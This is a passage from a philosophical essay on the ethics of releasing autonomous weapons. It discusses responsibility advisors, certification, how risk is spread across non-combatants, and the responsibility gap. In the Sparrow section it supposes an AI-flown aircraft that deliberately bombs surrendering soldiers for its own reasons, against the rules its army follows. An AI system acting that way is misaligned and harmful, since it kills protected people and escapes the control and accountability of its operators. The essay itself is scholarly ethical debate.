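Ronald Arkin and his colleagues Wagner and Duncan put a similar idea into a program that operators must go through before launch, the "responsibility advisor" described in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*. The operator enters their name, military identity number and date of last training, and the program checks whether they may run the mission. The operator then chooses a mission that a commander has already approved, reads in plain language what the robot must attack, and accepts each obligation separately. Next, the program shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, with relevant cases from the news. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility.

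The robot may use lethal force only if its orders require it, even when an attack would otherwise be permissible. This makes responsibility easier to trace, because every intended attack carries out an instruction that one person wrote and another accepted.

The design also lets humans overrule the robot. One operator can immediately stop it from firing. To make it fire against a prohibition, two authorised people must each send a separate command, and the system then notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues think it might be wiser to leave out this second kind of override, so that the system could err only by holding its fire.

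An experimenter playing an untrained user tested a prototype on two scenarios. One came from a 2006 news report of Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery. The program correctly told the user that the mission required firing on such fighters but forbade it near cultural property. The other came from footage in which a helicopter crew is told to kill a wounded man. In that case, the program displayed the duties owed to prisoners.

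The test showed that the right warnings appear on the screen, but not that a tired officer would read them. People often accept a website's terms without reading them, and officers may skip the warnings too. The group planned further experiments on whether operators who use the advisor follow the law more closely than those who don't.

### Scoring the robot's conduct in simulation

A rehearsal with a person at the keyboard doesn't show how the robot itself behaves in a difficult scene. Arkin, Wagner, Skinner and Hoffman are developing Autonomy Readiness Levels to measure that. The levels use a number for law and an optional letter for ethics beyond it. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, funds the work through a programme called Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values. The programme aims to develop objective, numerical benchmarks for how ethically difficult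 a future military use would be and how ready a system is for it. The "values" in its name include the laws of war, ethics and the commander's intent.

Arkin and colleagues begin with the claim that a weapon acts ethically, which nobody can check directly. They divide it into claims about the Defense Department's five principles for artificial intelligence, under which systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They keep dividing these into smaller claims until evidence can settle them, and the weapon gets a score under each principle.

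Much of the evidence comes from simulation. A simulator could produce many versions of case C, with the taxi, the convoy and the hospital in different places. The score combines the difficulty of the mission, the capabilities described in the weapon's design and test documents, and the weapon's conduct in these simulated scenes. Only the conduct changes from one run to the next.

The simulation comes closer than rehearsal to showing what a commander needs to know in case C, because it records what the weapon senses, how it interprets the scene and whether it attacks. However, scores above 1, the legal minimum, stand for percentage improvements on it, and it is unclear what it would mean to comply with the ban on attacking civilians 20% better than the minimum. A summary score for thousands of scenes could also hide a few terrible results unless the commander sees those separately. A simulation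 can also include only the kinds of scene its designers thought to build.

### Certification in place of control

Many who want to restrict autonomous weapons ask for "meaningful human control" over each use of force. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that such control is often an illusion. She proposes "meaningful human certification" instead, in which people would make the important decisions before launch.

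Adding a human to the last moments of an attack does not guarantee good judgement. Cummings gives the example of American fighter pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq in 1994, who mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. Humans were in control at every step, and investigators in one inquiry counted 130 human errors that contributed to the deaths. People under time pressure often miss relevant information, and even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to react.

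Cummings's proposal has two layers. At the strategic layer, a senior person certifies that a target is legitimate and sets the conditions under which it remains so. At the design layer, rigorous tests must show that the weapon identifies and attacks such targets better than humans would in similar circumstances, follows the rules of engagement, and resists hacking. She would also end American weapons manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

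The design requirement is stricter than the naval analogy, which requires only that the robot be qualified. Cummings thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets the design requirement for fixed, well-mapped targets such as buildings and bridges. In 2019, she did not think any weapon met it for moving or unexpected targets, because computer vision could fail on something as simple as a school bus lying on its side. Vision software has improved greatly since then, but engineers still have no agreed way to predict how a learning system will behave in untested conditions, which was her other worry.

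The strategic layer can fail too. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse, but the Central Intelligence Agency had provided the wrong coordinates, and reviewers did not catch the mistake. Cummings replies that in such a case it is at least clear who was accountable. The Russian drone attack on the Ukrainian gas station was also a failure at this layer.

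I think "certification" is too strong a word for what a commander can get from a test alone, but Cummings is right about the timing.

A rushed approval in the last seconds of an attack is worth little. But somebody must still check that each mission falls within the certificate's conditions, as with any test result. The proposal gives that job to a human in its strategic layer, so it keeps a good deal of human control but moves that control to before the launch.

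### What rehearsal cannot check

In a rehearsal, the person at the keyboard types "success", "failure" or "imminent breach", and the automaton treats the reply as true. At sea, the robot supplies the reply. If its sonar misses a fishing boat drifting 600 metres away, the robot doesn't report a breach. It completes its search, reports success and moves on to the next goal. The robot could therefore hit the boat even if all 75 sequences in case A were exactly what the commander wanted.

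The researchers' partial answer is to require that the robot first earn trust in each ability, including the ability to notice when it is about to breach a limit. Their software also rejects a mission if the robot has no listed feature for detecting one of its limits. This check catches a vehicle with no sonar but not one with poor sonar, because a person has to enter the claim that the feature works. *Meaningful Metrics for Demonstrating Ethical Supervision of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman and Blais, 2021) suggests test suites that engineers could rerun for each new software build, supervisor and mission.

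That seems good enough for case A. Perception becomes part of technical qualification, and testers can measure how often a sonar misses a boat. Case C is harder because the researchers require every limit to have a clear true-or-false answer. "Stay 1,000 metres from ships" meets that requirement, but "Do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive" does not until somebody has decided how much civilian harm would be excessive for this convoy. A commander could replace the rule with a fixed distance from hospitals, but that would forbid some lawful attacks and permit some unlawful ones. In their 2012 paper, Brutzman and colleagues conceded that coded ethical judgements could not yet be expected to match human ones, though they thought even primitive limits might be better than none.

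Rehearsal also depends on people noticing what it shows. In the same paper, the three researchers added a rule that if the vehicle could not search area A ethically, it should go straight to the rendezvous. In the first test run they printed, the user answers that an ethical search of area A is not possible, and the program orders a search of area B. The rule as written gives 18 possible sequences (the match with the earlier 18 is a coincidence), while going to area B gives 19. The researchers reported 19, said they had examined them all, and agreed that the program applied the limits correctly. The mismatch may just come from a printout of an older version, and an automatic comparison with the written rule would have caught it, but three experts missed it in a mission with five goals.

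### A subordinate who can say no

A soldier can question or refuse an order, and is legally expected to refuse one that is plainly criminal. This gives a commander's plan one more check, by someone who can see the scene and did not help write the orders.

The naval researchers accept that today's robots cannot refuse an order by reasoning from general principles, so they conclude that humans must write the limits explicitly before launch. Arkin and colleagues go further, answering "an unequivocal yes" to the question of whether an armed robot has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order. In their design, the robot refuses by holding its fire whenever a prohibition applies, as in the cemetery case.

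Such a refusal has some advantages over a soldier's, because neither fear of a superior nor a desire for revenge will make the robot give in. But the robot can refuse only on grounds that people thought of beforehand, and those people usually belong to the organisation that issues the orders. A pilot in case C might radio back that the apartment building looks full of families, though no rule mentioned apartment buildings. To get the same warning from the drone, its commander would have to foresee the problem and tell it to ask for approval before attacking near any large building. In a town, the drone might then have to ask before almost every attack.

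How much is lost by replacing a subordinate with a robot depends on the mission. In case B, a sailor with a few seconds to stop a missile has little opportunity to question anything, so replacing the sailor with an automatic gun loses little. The loss is much greater when the orders leave open who might be killed, because a subordinate's doubts are most useful then.

### Does a liable person make the release right?

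Naming a liable person does not settle whether releasing the robot is right. Brutzman and colleagues would make a single person legally and morally responsible for defining the mission correctly and ethically, and their method ends with somebody accepting that responsibility. But if a commander read every line of the drone's orders in case C, typed a name at the bottom and released it over a crowded street, the release would still be wrong, even though everyone would know whom to blame.

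Brutzman and Blais write that they are not interested in deciding whether specific activities are ethical, and they leave that to the people who carry out shared laws. Their method helps a commander give a robot exactly the orders intended. The commander must judge whether those orders are justified, just as with a human crew.

Liability can still help justify a release indirectly. A commander who expects to answer for a robot's mistakes has a reason to choose its area carefully and to cancel a doubtful mission. If a release would be wrong whenever nobody could answer for it, then naming someone who fairly can removes one objection. But it doesn't supply a positive reason for accepting the risk to other people. In case A, that reason is easy to find, because the risk is small and the sample may be useful. In case C, the commander needs a reason that could be given to the people in the apartment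 building, and signing the orders doesn't provide one.

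## The case from lower risk to non-combatants

A commander could tell the people in the apartment building that soldiers would have put them in more danger. The argument is that if a robot would wrong fewer people than soldiers would on the same mission, the commander may release it, and perhaps ought to, even if it is not perfect.

### Robots compared with actual soldiers

Arkin gives the best-known version of this argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He is convinced that robots can behave better in war than soldiers do, though he does not expect any robot to behave perfectly.

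Much of his evidence about soldiers comes from an anonymous survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines that the US Army ran in Iraq in 2006. About 10% admitted mistreating non-combatants. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information, and 17% agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Arkin also gives separate figures for the two services:

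| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know what to do | 28% | 31% |

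Stress made soldiers' conduct worse. Those who screened positive for mental health problems were twice as likely to hit or kick a non-combatant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

Arkin gives several reasons why a robot might do better. The most persuasive is that it doesn't have to protect itself. A soldier who can't tell whether an approaching man is armed may shoot, because waiting could be fatal. A robot can wait, and if the man turns out to be armed, at worst the army loses a machine. A robot also feels no anger or fear, and it can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. Arkin adds that people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect. He thinks this partly explains why the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

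In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin says that if robots could follow the laws of war better than soldiers, there might even be a moral imperative to use them. But he supported a moratorium until such weapons meet international standards, and he wants them used only in narrow missions alongside human troops. He later gave as examples room clearing, action against snipers, guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone, and high-intensity war between states. Room clearing is a surprising choice because there may be civilians in the room.

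In October 2015, an American crew mistakenly attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Howard (2023, *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*) argues that a drone built to Arkin's design would not have fired on the hospital unless a human overrode it. Its orders would have listed the hospital's coordinates as off limits, and it could have looked for a red cross or red crescent on the roof. That is plausible, but the drone would have depended on other people to load the right coordinates before the flight or to mark the roof with an emblem it could make out that night.

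### How often do soldiers kill the wrong people?

The survey is good evidence that many soldiers held ugly attitudes, but much weaker evidence about killing. Sara Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, reports that "mistreatment" meant stealing from a non-combatant, damaging property needlessly, or hitting or kicking someone. Gale Pollock, then the Army's acting surgeon general, said that the troops with these hostile thoughts had not acted on them. Her claim is hard to reconcile with the 10% who admitted mistreatment, but she was right to distinguish hostile attitudes from war crimes.

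Arkin uses the survey as evidence that soldiers behave badly, but it did not measure how often they attack people they should not. About half of those questioned would not commit to reporting a comrade who killed an innocent person, so army records may not help much either, and the exact rate is unknown.

Whether robots would kill fewer non-combatants also depends on why soldiers kill them. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill 90 non-combatants in a campaign, 30 out of anger or revenge and 60 by mistake. Robots would prevent the 30 deliberate killings, but they would still kill more people overall if they killed more than 90 by mistake, one and a half times as many as the soldiers did. If nearly all the deaths were mistakes, robots would have to be about as good as soldiers at telling combatants from non-combatants to avoid killing more people, because few deaths would be prevented by removing anger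 and revenge.

Some killing of civilians is also a matter of policy. Arkin lists genocide and collective punishment among its causes, and says that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. But a robot without hatred could still carry out the orders of a commander motivated by it.

Soldiers' conduct can also improve. After officers in Iraq led their own troops through ethics training, the share of soldiers reporting needless damage to private property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%. A commander who could send well-trained troops should compare the robot with them rather than with the average soldier of 2006.

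In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2024), who teaches at the US Military Academy, objects that Arkin's standard is harder to meet than it looks. Schieman says it is hard to imagine a better moral reason for adopting these weapons than reducing avoidable harm. But a broad rule can apply in countless situations that nobody has listed, so it is much harder to turn into computer commands than a fixed limit on where a robot may fire. Soldiers who break the law of war nearly always understand what it requires, while machines generally have not. A robot might therefore follow precise rules better than soldiers do and still do worse when a rule needs interpretation.

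Howard replies that it is a question for research how well machines can tell targets apart, and that the difficulty depends on the mission. In its autonomous mode, the British Brimstone missile only has to distinguish kinds of vehicle, such as tanks and passenger cars, inside a set area. A robot guarding a checkpoint would have to make much finer distinctions. The comparative argument is therefore most convincing for narrow missions, as some opponents accept. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) concedes that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged, though he still thinks such targeting is wrong for other reasons.

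### Sparing the commander's own troops

Commanders also have a duty to the people they send, which the philosopher Bradley Strawser states as the *principle of unnecessary risk* (quoted in Olsthoorn, *Killing from a Safe Distance*, 2022). Someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must not expose that person to a potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. The means must also not violate justice or make the world worse. Strawser concluded that an army fighting a just war must use remotely piloted drones instead of crewed aircraft wherever the drones can do the job about as well.

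Strawser's principle clearly applies in case A, where the commander should not risk a diver if the underwater vehicle can collect the sample as well as a diver could. It settles much less in case C, because it allows only means that do not violate justice, and the dispute is over whether releasing the drone would be just to the people nearby. Strawser did not extend his conclusion to autonomous weapons. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA, Riesen (2022) notes that Strawser thought the objections to them strong enough to override the principle.

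Lucas combines this duty to troops with Arkin's comparison. He thinks an army must reduce the risk to its troops as far as possible and must also use whichever available means is likely to comply most closely with the laws of war. The two duties agree when a robot both lowers the risk to troops and follows the law better than they would. He does not say which duty takes priority when a robot protects the troops but follows the law less well than they would.

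Lucas would also have testers set numerical benchmarks for human performance, in the conditions where the army expects to use the robot, before they judge the machine. That requirement is sensible, and the Iraq survey did not provide the figure needed to meet it.

### How reliable does the robot have to be?

Arkin compares totals and prefers the smaller one. Many people reject that way of reasoning about killing. An army may not deliberately bomb a village to frighten the enemy into surrender, even if ending the war early would save more lives than the bombs took. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller set out to defend some armed robots without relying on totals. They ask whether the robots would distribute risk in a way that is fair to each person exposed to it.

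Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, start with a concept from ordinary engineering, a system's *tolerance level*, which is the degree of reliability it must reach. Setting that level requires weighing the cost of making the system more reliable against the system's value, the harm its failures would do, and who would suffer that harm. The moral and legal requirements can differ.

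The specification for a bridge might require it to stand for 100 years, at temperatures from −20 to 50°C, through earthquakes of a certain strength, under vehicles of up to 5 tons. If the bridge collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. If it collapses because someone drove a 7-ton truck over it, the driver is to blame. If the engineer met the legal standard but the standard was too lax, and the engineer could not have been expected to know that, the public authorities are to blame.

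But the bridge might also collapse in a flood that comes once in 300 years. Making it strong enough to survive might have taken money that would have done more good elsewhere. In that case, people may die without anyone having done wrong.

Mefloquine, a malaria drug, makes some patients hallucinate. If the acceptable rate is 1 patient in 1,000, one hallucinating patient doesn't show that the drug exceeds it, so regulators have to look at a large number of patients. The company that sells the drug may owe compensation to patients who are harmed, because it knew some would be, but it is not to blame if selling the drug was justified.

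An armed robot has conditions of use, like the bridge, and a failure rate that a single case cannot reveal, like the drug. Simpson and Müller's example is a robot that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. Suppose that was the permitted rate and a robot hit two non-combatants in its first 100 attacks on combatants. A robot that exactly met the standard would do that badly or worse about a quarter of the time. It would hit four or more only about 2% of the time, so investigators would have to see four non-combatants hit before bad luck became an unlikely explanation. An army could therefore use a substandard robot for some time before anyone could tell from its record.

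### Deaths for which nobody is to blame

The same scheme divides the blame when a robot kills the wrong person. Public authorities must set the tolerance level and license only robots that meet it. Engineers must build the robot to that level, and commanders must use it only in the conditions the license covers.

Suppose that in case C the drone misidentifies the taxi and destroys it with the driver inside. If the drone was licensed only for open country, the commander is to blame for releasing it near a town. The engineers are to blame if they skipped the tests on civilian cars, and the regulators are to blame if they allowed too many errors of this kind. Simpson and Müller gave this account in reply to Sparrow's argument that nobody could be held responsible.

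Yet the drone might have killed the driver even if everyone did what morality required. If the tolerance level allows any errors, some deaths will be nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller accept this, reasoning that people cannot be blamed for failing to do what they were not required to do.

Simpson and Müller do not deny that the taxi driver had a right not to be attacked. They rely on the philosopher Judith Thomson's distinction between *infringing* a right, which is acting against it, and *violating* it, which is acting against it when one should not. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and a bystander diverts it to a side track, where it kills one. If diverting it was permissible, the bystander infringed that worker's right without violating it. They think releasing a sufficiently reliable drone might likewise infringe the driver's right without violating it.

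The trolley is an awkward example for them because the usual reason for diverting it is that five deaths are worse than one, and they want an argument that doesn't depend on adding up lives. They need another reason why the driver could accept the risk beforehand.

Even when no one is to blame for a death, there could still be a duty to compensate. Lucas proposes something similar, treating errors that happen despite due care as a matter of product liability. Money may be little comfort to the driver's family, but it would at least make the army that gains from the robot bear part of the loss.

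### Four ways to distribute a risk

No blameless deaths are acceptable if the tolerance level must be *strict*, meaning that morality allows no errors at all. Simpson and Müller first give the argument that it must be. Non-combatants in the country under attack never agreed to the risk from robots and seem to gain nothing from it. The attacking army keeps its own soldiers safe while exposing other people to its machines. If the army can't guarantee that its robots will never attack the wrong person, it seems to have no right to use them.

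Simpson and Müller test this argument with an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Each person in a population of 20 million faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 will die on average. Lenman compares two policies for reducing the deaths, E and F, and Simpson and Müller add two more, G and H.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths | Does anyone's risk rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
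| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 | No |
| E | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 | No |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 1 + 10 = 11 | Yes, for 1 million people |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 0 + 10 = 10 | No |
| H | 1 in 2 million for all 20 million | 10 | No |

F leads to 9 fewer deaths than E, so it is better on total deaths alone. But it achieves this by making one million people five times as likely to die. Ten of them will die under F, whereas two would have died if nobody had done anything. Pointing out that the other 19 million are now much safer does not justify this to them.

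Lenman explains that people who impose a risk must take all reasonable precautions for *each* person they expose, and must be able to justify the risk by reasons that person has. E meets this standard because it halves everyone's risk, but F doesn't, because the unlucky million have no reason of their own to accept it.

If releasing armed robots had the same structure as F, it would be wrong even if it saved lives overall. Simpson and Müller argue that it can have the structure of G instead. The ten million people with no risk correspond to the attacking army's soldiers, who stay out of the fight. The other ten million correspond to non-combatants on the other side, who still face some danger, but less than before. The non-combatants gain less than the soldiers, but they still gain, so they have a reason to accept the change.

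They compare the case to a valley where floods sometimes drown people. The council builds a dam, which creates a new danger because it could burst. If the villagers are less likely to drown with the dam than without it, they have good reason to want it built.

H would be fairer than G, because it leads to the same ten deaths but spreads the risk equally. Simpson and Müller agree that people should choose H if it were available. They think robots don't make it available, because a robot removes the risk to its own side's soldiers and nobody can share that benefit with the other side's civilians. Refusing G only because it is unequal would leave the civilians in more danger than necessary. If inequality were enough reason to refuse G, it would also be wrong to rescue some people from a massacre when one could not rescue everyone.

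### Two conditions for release

Let r₁ be the risk of unjust death that non-combatants face from an all-human force, and r₂ the risk they face from a force that includes robots. Simpson and Müller set two conditions:

- r₂ must be lower than r₁.
- r₂ must be as low as technology allows.

A robot must meet both conditions. It fails the first if it is more dangerous than soldiers, even if no one could make it safer. If it halves the risk when its makers could feasibly have cut it to a tenth, it fails the second. Protecting the attacker's own troops does not make up for either failure, since Simpson and Müller reject the view that an army may increase the danger to enemy civilians to reduce the danger to its soldiers. This also answers the question Lucas leaves open.

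The second condition would be unreasonable if it meant that an army must spend without limit for a tiny improvement. But their account of the bridge lets engineers weigh costs, and elsewhere they speak of reducing the risk as far as is *reasonably* possible. On that reading, the condition is demanding but not absurd. They add that the law might still hold someone liable for every wrongful death, because that would give manufacturers and armies a strong reason to prevent such deaths.

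They think some robots will meet both conditions, most obviously in combat between aircraft, underwater, in space and on nearly uninhabited land. Case B fits this description well if there are no civilians near the ship. They also thought in 2015 that robots could soon patrol defined areas looking for armoured vehicles in eastern Ukraine, or for the pickup trucks with mounted machine guns that Islamic State used in Syria and Iraq.

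A release must meet the conditions to be justified, but Simpson and Müller do not claim that meeting them is enough. Much still depends on how a commander works out r₁ and r₂.

### If soldiers would not have gone

The dam helps the villagers because the floods would have come anyway, but the army decides whether an attack happens. If the choice is between sending a drone and sending nobody, comparing the drone's risk to non-combatants with the risk from soldiers is a mistake.

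The difference is easy to put in numbers. Let p be the probability that the commander would have sent soldiers if no robot had been available. Without the robot, the risk to non-combatants from this mission is p × r₁. Releasing the robot reduces their risk only if

r₂ < p × r₁

If the drone is half as dangerous as soldiers, sending it lowers the risk to non-combatants only when the chance that soldiers would otherwise have gone is more than one half. If the soldiers would certainly have stayed at home, any risk from the drone is an increase.

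Olsthoorn makes this point about remotely piloted drones. They may kill fewer civilians than crewed aircraft would on the same mission, but armies also use them where crewed aircraft are not an option, as in targeted killings in Pakistan and Yemen. Compared with using no force, these strikes cause more civilian deaths.

A commander might still have a good reason to release the drone in case C when no soldiers would have gone instead. Destroying the convoy might protect civilians elsewhere, or matter enough to the battle to justify some danger to the people nearby. But these reasons depend on the value of the mission, and the commander could no longer claim that using the drone had made the people in the apartment building safer.

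The same difficulty applies to whole wars, if robots make leaders more willing to start them. Simpson and Müller call this objection serious and leave it open. Riesen replies that the objection applies to every technology that makes fighting safer for one side, and that critics need evidence that autonomous weapons are different. *The Automation of Authority* reports the political theorist Heather Roff's argument that planning to use such weapons can make even a defensive war disproportionate, because of how they are likely to affect the way it ends. Riesen's reply has some force against a general ban, but it is less help to a commander who knows, on a particular day, that the alternative to the robot is to do nothing.

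The dam also differs from a robot because the council doesn't cause the floods, whereas the army would impose both the risk from soldiers and the risk from robots. If a council threatened to flood the valley and then offered to flood it less often, the villagers would not owe it any thanks. The comparison with r₁ therefore works only if the attack by soldiers would have been justified. An army fighting an unjust war can't defend its robots by saying that its soldiers would have killed more people, though its victims may still be glad that fewer people are killed.

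### People who look like targets

Simpson and Müller treat non-combatants as a single group with a single level of risk, but a robot could reduce their average risk while making some of them much less safe. For example, a robot sent to attack armed pickups in Syria could endanger the many civilians who also drive pickups, because from above a drill or a bundle of pipes may look a little like a gun.

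Imagine a town of 10,000 civilians, of whom 500 drive pickups. If soldiers attack the fighters there, each civilian has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed, so about 10 will die. Robots rarely mistake anyone else for a fighter, but they sometimes mistake a loaded pickup for an armed one:

| Civilians | Risk with soldiers | Expected deaths | Risk with robots | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
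| 9,500 others | 1 in 1,000 | 9.5 | 1 in 9,500 | 1 |
| 500 pickup drivers | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 1 in 100 | 5 |
| All 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 6 in 10,000 | 6 |

The average risk has fallen by 40%, so r₂ is below r₁ for the town as a whole. But the drivers are ten times as likely to die as before. This is policy F again, and the drivers could object to it exactly as Lenman's unlucky million could.

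Simpson and Müller might reply that soldiers also shoot at pickups, and they could well be right. If the drivers' risk from soldiers had been 1 in 50, the robots would have halved it, and everyone in the town would have gained. To find out whether the robots lower the drivers' risk, the commander has to compare the two risks for the drivers separately. Since the argument rests on justifying the risk to each person, r₂ should be below r₁ for every group whose risk the army can identify beforehand, not just on average.

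Taken to an extreme, that requirement would forbid almost everything. If a robot ever makes mistakes, someone will die in an attack by robots who would have survived one by soldiers. But nobody knows before the attack who that will be, and that person may have had good reason to prefer the robots. The pickup drivers are different because they know beforehand what they drive, and the army could know it too.

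Checking each group separately requires many more trials. To show 99.9% reliability on civilian pickups, the army would need nearly 3,000 error-free trials on pickups alone, not counting successes with buses and bicycles. The army must also anticipate which groups might be at special risk. In the July 2026 attack in Ukraine, for example, they were people who happened to be near propane tanks.

### If remote control is safer than either

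A commander usually has options besides soldiers on the ground and a released robot, such as a drone whose remote crew approves each attack. Suppose such drones would kill 4 civilians in the same town and would not put any group at higher risk than soldiers would. The released robots would still kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, 6 rather than 10, but more than the drones.

Simpson and Müller note that remotely piloted weapons redistribute risk in the same way as autonomous ones, and must also be safer for non-combatants than all-human forces. They do not directly compare the two kinds of weapon. But their second condition seems to rule out releasing the robot if an army has remote crews available and knows that they would kill fewer non-combatants, because the army would be failing to take a reasonable precaution.

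Strawser's principle gives no reason to prefer the robot to a remotely piloted machine, because the remote crew is already out of physical danger. Arkin's best reason doesn't either. A remotely piloted machine also has nobody aboard to protect, so its crew can wait to see whether the approaching man is armed. The robot's remaining advantages are its speed, its ability to combine information and its lack of anger. A commander would need evidence that these outweigh the crew's better understanding of what they see. Arkin points out that crews have misused remotely piloted drones too, so the commander can't assume that the crew is safer for non-combatants.

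Riesen extends Strawser's principle to argue that autonomy has an advantage of its own. He thinks an army should also spare its people unnecessary psychological harm and unnecessary *moral risk*, the risk of becoming guilty of something terrible. Remote crews face both. Howard says that they often watch their targets for hours and get to know the families around them, which partly explains their high reported rates of post-traumatic stress.

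Riesen argues that using autonomous weapons would spread the guilt for mistakes among designers, testers, regulators and commanders, which is better than placing it all on one young pilot. He compares guilt to pain. It is worse for one person to suffer 100 units of pain than for 100 people to suffer one unit each, because pain gets disproportionately worse as it becomes more intense.

An army should prevent harm to its crews if it can do so without endangering anyone else. But Riesen's argument for a duty to use an autonomous weapon applies only if the weapon follows the laws of war at least as well, on average, as weapons with a human approving each attack. It would not apply in the town, where remote crews would kill 4 people and robots 6. The pain comparison is also weaker than it looks, because guilt that nobody feels strongly may not make anyone more careful.

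Soldiers could also accept more risk to reduce the risk to civilians. Michael Walzer, a philosopher of war, argues that soldiers must try to reduce civilian deaths, not just avoid intending them, and must accept some danger to themselves in doing so. Olsthoorn illustrates the alternative with the 1999 Kosovo war, in which about 500 civilians died and NATO lost nobody. NATO's bombing would have been more precise if its aircraft had flown lower, where they were easier to shoot down.

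This casts doubt on the claim that nothing like policy H is available. In case C, a soldier on a nearby hill might see that someone is in the taxi and tell the drone's crew not to fire. Posting the soldier there would put him in some danger but reduce the danger to the driver. Simpson and Müller's second condition is only about what technology can do, but their reason for it, that an army must take reasonable precautions, seems to apply to posting a soldier too. Olsthoorn rightly warns against accepting danger for its own sake, since sending a crewed aircraft low over a town would be pointless if a drone could do the job with less risk to everybody.

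Remote control does not always work. An enemy can jam the radio link, a vehicle deep under water may have no link at all, and in case B a distant operator would have too little time to approve each burst. The commander then has to compare releasing the robot with the remaining options. If the drone in case C loses its link, one of those options is to have it fly home.

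## The objection that nobody answers for what the robot does

Suppose a commander compares the risks honestly and releases a robot because every alternative would endanger more non-combatants. The robot then kills people it should have spared, and their families ask who is responsible. Some philosophers think that if nobody is, the commander should not have released the robot, however good its record.

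The best-known version of this objection is in Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft, flown by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. It does so deliberately, for reasons of its own, and not because it mistook them for anyone else or had confused orders. Perhaps guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or the bombing would frighten other troops. If a human pilot did this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom they should charge when the machine does it.

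### Sparrow's argument

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An army fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes, and especially for wrongful ones.
2. When an autonomous weapon chooses to kill wrongfully, the only candidates are its designers, the commander who sent it and the weapon itself.
3. The designers cannot fairly answer for a choice they could neither predict nor control.
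4. The commander cannot fairly answer for it, because the orders did not determine what the weapon chose.
5. The weapon cannot answer for it, because nobody can really punish a machine.
6. So such a weapon typically leaves nobody to answer for the wrongful deaths it causes.
7. It is therefore wrong to use it.

Sparrow thinks that accepting responsibility for killing people is the least respect an army owes its enemies. Without it, the army treats them "like vermin". Their families are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. Responsibility also matters in practice, because courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify the criminals. Sparrow allows that accidents happen in any war and that sometimes nobody is responsible for them, but he objects to weapons whose nature makes such cases typical.

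Designers are responsible if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle takes over the responsibility. A weapon that learns from experience may also do things that nobody could have predicted from its original program. Sparrow compares blaming the designers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

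The commander seems a more natural person to hold responsible. An artillery officer knows that shells sometimes land off target, and answers for the people they kill. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for existing weapons, including those that steer themselves, but rejects it for a weapon that really chooses its own targets. He argues that the more the choice belongs to the machine, the less fair it is to punish an officer for it.

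An army could dock a machine's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that mattered morally. If it did, it would be a moral person, and the army would have to mourn its loss as it mourns a soldier's, even though it sent robots to avoid such losses.

An army could insist that the commander take the blame. Sparrow therefore concludes that using these weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who must answer for them.

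He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but too immature to answer for what they do. This problem would remain even if the children were reliable, and he says a child assassin might kill a particular enemy more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height. If he is right, no test record could remove his objection.

### Matthias's broader gap

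The drone in case C is far simpler than Sparrow's aircraft. People chose its goals, its zones and its kinds of target, and it has no values of its own that could conflict with theirs. If it destroys the taxi, it has failed at its task rather than rebelled. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, stress that Sparrow's argument did not apply to any military robot that existed when they wrote.

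In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) introduced the term *responsibility gap* for harm that a machine causes and for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Matthias starts from the principle that people answer only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between courses of action. With ordinary machines, the maker passes control to the user through the instructions. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible because everyone knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible because no user could have expected it.

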